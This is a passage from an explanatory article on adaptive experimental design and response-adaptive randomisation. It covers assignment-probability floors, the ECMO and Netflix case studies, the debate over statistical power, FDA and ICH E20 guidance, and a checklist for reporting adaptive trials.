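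When each action is a combination of elements, the number of arms can be enormous. *On Pareto Optimality for the Multinomial Logistic Bandit* (2025) points out that treating each selection of products as a separate arm leads to large estimation errors. Xie, Cao and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design*, avoid this by assuming that a combination's reward is the sum of its elements' rewards. With their algorithms, recording each element's reward instead of only the total reduces the estimation error, while regret stays of the same order. The assumption is strong, and their paper cites evidence from a video platform that joint effects can be far from additive.

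If one person's treatment affects other people, each action is a full assignment of treatments to everyone. With two possible reminders and 20 connected patients, there are over a million assignments. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that in some such problems regret grows linearly under every rule. They make the problem manageable by grouping people into clusters and summarising their neighbours' treatments, for example as "at least one treated neighbour". The designer must decide which effects of other people's treatments matter before trading precision against reward.

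### Setting a floor on assignment probabilities

It can be easier to name the smallest effect worth detecting than to choose $\lambda$ or $\alpha$. Yao, Brunskill and colleagues (2020), in *Power Constrained Bandits*, turn that effect into limits on the assignment probabilities. Suppose $n$ patients each get A with a constant probability $\pi$, and outcomes have standard deviation $\sigma$ under both reminders. The estimated effect then has variance $\sigma^2/(n\pi(1-\pi))$. To detect an effect $\delta$ with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, $\delta$ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Since $2.8^2$ is about 7.85, the floor is

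$$\pi_{\min} = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 4D}}{2}, \qquad D = \frac{7.85\,\sigma^2}{n\,\delta^2}.$$

The clinic can proceed as follows:

1. Choose $\delta$ as the smallest effect that would change a decision. If B costs more and is worth buying only if it raises attendance by at least 0.05, then $\delta = 0.05$.
2. Set $n$ and $\sigma$. For a yes-or-no outcome, $\sigma = 0.5$ is always large enough.
3. Calculate $D$. If it exceeds 1/4, even an equal split has too little power, so the clinic needs more patients or a larger $\delta$.
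4. Run the chosen randomised rule, but raise any probability below $\pi_{\min}$ to $\pi_{\min}$ and reduce the other reminder's probability to match.
5. Before starting, simulate the whole plan and its analysis with effects of zero and $\delta$. If the power is too low, raise the floor or add patients.

For 10,000 patients, the formula gives:

| Smallest effect worth detecting | Floor | Attendances lost at the floor if the true effect is that size |
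|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.0% | 20 |
| 0.05 | 8.6% | 43 |
| 0.03 | 32% | 96 |
| 0.02 | None (needs about 19,600 patients) | – |

If the clinic sets the floor for an effect of 0.05 and the true effect is 0.1, it loses 86 attendances to the floor. It loses more while the rule is still learning which reminder is better.

Yao and colleagues run a separate algorithm for each user, so different users' data are independent. Simulation matters for the clinic because its rule learns from one patient to the next, which can distort an ordinary test. Li, Rafferty and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery*, show how much such learning can change the required sample size. They planned an experiment comparing five educational messages with a control, to detect a difference of 0.025 in exam scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The table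 gives the number of participants needed for 80% power.

| Rule | Participants | Expected average score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 906 | 0.810 |
| Thompson sampling | 4,186 | 0.825 |
| Thompson sampling, with 30% of assignments uniformly random | 1,338 | 0.819 |

With an ordinary t-test, Thompson sampling appeared to need only 2,767 participants, but the test's false positive rate was 7.2%. The figures in the table instead use cut-offs from simulations of the assignment rule. Mixing in uniform assignments gave each of the six arms at least a 5% chance of being assigned. This floor kept more than half of Thompson sampling's improvement in scores and required 432 more participants than equal randomisation, compared with 3,280 more without the floor.

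## Running and reporting an adaptive trial

A minimum assignment probability also ensures that every arm gets enough people for a comparison. Robert Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan set no such minimum in its 1985 trial of ECMO in newborns with failing lungs. The trial's urn assigned only one of the 12 infants to conventional treatment, and that infant was the only one who died.

### ECMO after 1985

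One death is very little evidence about conventional treatment. Even if 95% of infants survived with it, a single infant given it would die one time in 20. The team could have foreseen such a small group. If ECMO saved every infant and conventional treatment saved none, the urn would assign at most one of 12 infants to conventional treatment in 32% of trials.

Critics strongly criticised the study, and *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* describes the next trial as a response to them. Pearl O'Rourke's team in Boston published that trial in 1989. They randomised infants until four had died on one treatment, then gave all later infants the other. Four of the 10 infants on conventional treatment died, while all of the first nine on ECMO survived. The team then treated 20 more infants with ECMO, and 19 survived.

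If we treat the group sizes as fixed, the randomised infants alone give a one-sided p-value of 0.054. Including the 20 later infants lowers it to 0.011, but nobody received conventional treatment in that period, so any improvement in general care would make ECMO look more effective. *Pediatric ECMO Research* reports that both trials caused controversy over randomisation and consent. In Boston, the investigators asked for consent only from the parents of infants assigned to ECMO.

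A British trial in the 1990s randomly assigned 185 infants in equal proportions to referral to an ECMO centre or to conventional care. About a third of those referred to an ECMO centre died, compared with almost three fifths of those assigned to conventional care, and the organisers stopped recruiting early because ECMO was clearly better. Across four trials with 244 infants, 77% survived with ECMO and 44% without it. (The review of congenital heart disease gives 244 as the size of the conventional group alone.) ECMO also did better in the Michigan trial, but the survival rates there, 100% with ECMO and 0% without it, greatly exaggerated the difference.

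### Netflix's prepaid-card experiment

Netflix spent about two months testing its sign-up page in Italy, as Ham, Lindon and colleagues report in *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022). About 125,000 visitors saw either the usual page or one stating clearly that Netflix accepts Postepay, a popular prepaid card. To move quickly to the better page, Netflix used top-two Thompson sampling, which sometimes redraws until a different arm has the highest draw, so the runner-up keeps getting visitors.

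The estimated effect on the sign-up rate was −0.0033, and the confidence sequence included zero throughout. A separate non-adaptive experiment with more than 100,000 people also found no significant difference.

The confidence sequence could rule out an effect as large as 0.05 after about 60,000 visitors, and one of 0.02 after about 100,000. With an equal split and a sample size fixed in advance, an ordinary interval for 100,000 visitors would extend at most 0.006 on either side of the estimate. The confidence sequence is less precise partly because it allows the trial to stop at any time, and partly because it uses inverse probability weights and a variance estimate that is deliberately too high. Subtracting a prediction from each outcome before weighting can make it much more precise. In one simulation by Ham and colleagues, a good prediction cut the average time needed to detect an effect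 from 36 periods to 5.5, while a prediction from a wrong model cut it only from 34 to 29.

Another Netflix experiment suggests that early stopping can protect people even with an equal split. The company tested a form that automatically formatted credit card numbers, but a technical fault in the Firefox browser caused the form to reduce the sign-up rate by about 20 percentage points. The experiment ran for two weeks with about 30,000 visitors. Half of them saw the form, so Netflix lost roughly 3,000 sign-ups. In a later reanalysis, the confidence sequence excluded zero before the 70th visitor. Such sequences are only approximately valid in small samples, but stopping after 1,000 visitors would still have limited the loss to about 100 sign-ups.

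### Job-search help in Jordan

An adaptive experiment can also optimise an outcome measured too early. Caria and colleagues (2023) tested whether a small cash grant, information or psychological support would help Syrian refugees and Jordanians find work. Their algorithm combined Thompson sampling with some uniformly random assignment, and targeted treatments using people's characteristics.

The treatments had little immediate effect on employment overall, although targeting raised it by about 1 percentage point, or 20%. But after four months, the cash grant had a sizeable effect on the employment and earnings of Syrians. The algorithm had learned from early employment, so it couldn't shift assignments toward cash in response to a benefit that appeared only later. The trial also assigned some participants uniformly at random, so every treatment kept receiving participants and the researchers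 could still compare the treatments' later effects.

Our clinic could have the same problem. A reminder might raise attendance at the next appointment but annoy patients into leaving the clinic within a year. An algorithm that learns only from attendance would keep sending the reminder.

### Thompson sampling in university courses

In *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm*, Williams, Nogas and colleagues (2021) describe experiments in three university courses. After students attempted an online homework problem, Thompson sampling chose which explanation, hint or learning tip they saw. The instructors liked getting better messages to students quickly but worried about what general conclusions they could draw.

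The researchers therefore simulated experiments with two arms and yes-or-no outcomes. They measured false positives with equal arms, and power with success rates of 0.45 and 0.55:

| Assignment and test | False positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split, ordinary test | 5% | 80% |
| Thompson sampling, ordinary test | Up to 13% | 56% |
| Thompson sampling, cut-offs from simulating the algorithm | 5% | 17% |

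The 56% power overstates how well Thompson sampling performs, because the ordinary test also finds differences too often when there are none. Once the researchers corrected the false positive rate, power fell to 17%. Inverse probability weighting reduced the bias of the averages but changed the false positive rate and power only slightly. Welch's t-test and a Bayesian analysis had similar problems.

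We can compare this loss with the most students could gain. By the usual formula, an equal split needs about 780 participants for 80% power here. Giving all 780 the better message would produce only about 39 more correct answers than an equal split. An instructor who will reuse the message for years should prefer the equal split, or at least a rule with a high minimum probability for each message. The 17% comes from one algorithm and one test, so it is not the best that adaptive assignment can do in general.

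### What health studies measure

*Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 health and biostatistics studies published between January 2010 and October 2025. Most of the studies developed or evaluated methods, and only five were primarily applied. Of those five, two reported trial results, two described trial designs, and one described a system for allocating COVID-19 tests to travellers.

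For each study, the reviewers asked which performance measures were relevant and whether the researchers had evaluated them numerically. Stating a power target or reporting a confidence interval didn't count as evaluation.

| Measure | Studies where it was relevant | Studies that evaluated it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 32 | 26 |
| False positive rate | 32 | 23 |
| Bias of the estimate | 35 | 8 |
| Coverage of the interval | 12 | 5 |

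So a reader can usually find out how often a method detects an effect, but much less often whether it estimates the effect's size correctly. The search may have exaggerated this difference, because it required terms related to hypothesis testing and could have missed studies of estimation. One reviewer also did most of the screening alone.

The first of two simulations from the review had 600 participants and used their characteristics in both the assignment and the analysis. It put 58.4% of participants on the better treatment and had 85.0% power, compared with 74.2% power for equal randomisation and a t-test. The difference in analysis may explain some or all of the improvement in power.

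The second simulation had 116 participants and used the Gittins index, which values each arm by its expected reward plus what further trials could reveal. It put 87.9% of participants on the better treatment, but power was 23.7%, compared with 90.0% for equal randomisation.

### The medical debate

Supporters of adaptive randomisation argue that patients in a trial shouldn't receive an inferior treatment more often than necessary. In the Gittins example, about 44 more of the 116 patients get the better treatment than would under an equal split. Whether this is worth the loss of power depends on how many later patients the trial's result will affect.

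Suppose doctors will switch to the better treatment only if the trial detects a difference. The Gittins design lowers the chance of detecting one by 66 percentage points. If more than about 66 patients are treated after the trial, their expected loss exceeds the gain to patients in the trial. By this measure, the equal split is clearly better for a common disease, but the adaptive design can be better for a very rare one, because most of the patients who will ever need the treatment may be in the trial.

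Opponents such as Proschan and Evans also worry about changes in who enrols, which can distort a pooled comparison just as the snowy and mild weeks did. Doctors who guess the next assignment may hold some patients back, and patients may wait if they expect better odds of getting the more effective treatment later. Such delays would be dangerous in an urgent illness.

Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, reply that these objections apply to some rules much more than others:

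- Adaptive rules don't always reduce power. Some aim for precision instead of patient benefit, and a trial with several new treatments can gain power if it protects the size of the control group.
- The risk of sending most patients to the inferior treatment also varies. A rule that changes its probabilities slowly is less likely to do this than one that reacts strongly to early results.
- Time trends cause fewer false positives under milder rules, and analysts can adjust for time or use a randomisation test.

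These replies support carefully chosen designs, not Thompson sampling analyzed with an ordinary t-test. According to Song and colleagues, Robertson's review also calls for methods that are valid in small samples and lose less power, and notes that researchers rarely report the quality of their estimates.

In a two-arm trial, an equal split with planned early stopping is often a strong alternative to adaptive randomisation, as the British ECMO trial showed. It limits the number of patients on the inferior treatment when the difference is large, and it keeps the groups comparable throughout. The case for adaptive randomisation is stronger when there are many arms, outcomes arrive quickly and few patients outside the trial will depend on the result.

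### Regulatory guidance

In its final guidance on adaptive designs, issued in 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts response-adaptive randomisation if the analysis takes the design into account. *FDA's Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* explains that sponsors should also keep investigators and participants from learning about adaptive changes as much as possible. This is especially important for adaptive randomisation, because anyone who sees the recent assignments may be able to guess which treatment is ahead.

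The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators, is preparing a guideline called E20. It endorsed the draft, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), on 25 June 2025. The FDA released the text for comment that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), marked "Not for implementation". The draft covers confirmatory trials, which test whether a treatment works well enough for approval. Its principles include controlling false positives, estimating effects appropriately and protecting the trial's integrity, according to pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*.

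Drug companies generally praised the draft guideline but objected to having to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than a conventional one, as Eglovitch reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (2026). One reason for the extra work may be that an adaptive rule can produce group sizes that nobody would have chosen, as in the Michigan trial.

ICH did not finalize E20 at its June 2026 meeting, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*. ICH scheduled its next Assembly for 17 and 18 November 2026, so a sponsor should check the guideline's status before relying on the draft.

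### What to fix, record and report

Before the first participant, the team should fix:

- the effect it wants to estimate, and the population and period that effect refers to
- the outcome that drives the algorithm, how long to wait for it, and any later outcome that matters more
- the assignment rule, including its priors, batches, minimum probabilities and minimum group sizes
- when the trial can stop, who can see interim results, and who can override an assignment
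- the final analysis, tested by simulating the whole design with equal arms, small gaps, the expected effect and a time trend.

In each round, the system should record:

- the date, the context, and the version of the code and data that the algorithm used
- the probability of every available arm, including those it didn't choose
- the arm it assigned and the arm the participant actually received
- the outcome and when it arrived, including missing outcomes
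- any override, with the reason and the person's intended choice.

Song and colleagues recommend stating whether the final analysis is adjusted for adaptive assignment, relies on properties of the design, or is conventional, and why it suits the rule. The report should also include:

- the number of participants and the average outcome for each arm in each period, as well as the totals
- estimates and intervals for all the arms, including those the algorithm abandoned
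- simulated false positive rates, power, bias and coverage, where they are relevant
- the benefit to participants compared with an equal split
- every change to the plan and the reason for it.

A reader should be cautious if:

- one arm has only a handful of participants, or nearly all of them enrolled early
- the report pools all periods although the assignment probabilities and the participants changed
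- the analysis uses an ordinary test without explaining why it suits the assignment rule
- the team stopped when the result looked good but calculated the interval as if the sample size had been fixed
- the report gives an estimate only for the winning arm
- the assignment probabilities are missing, or the team reconstructed them afterwards
- the simulations cover only large differences, or quote power without the false positive rate
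- good outcomes reached the algorithm sooner than bad ones.
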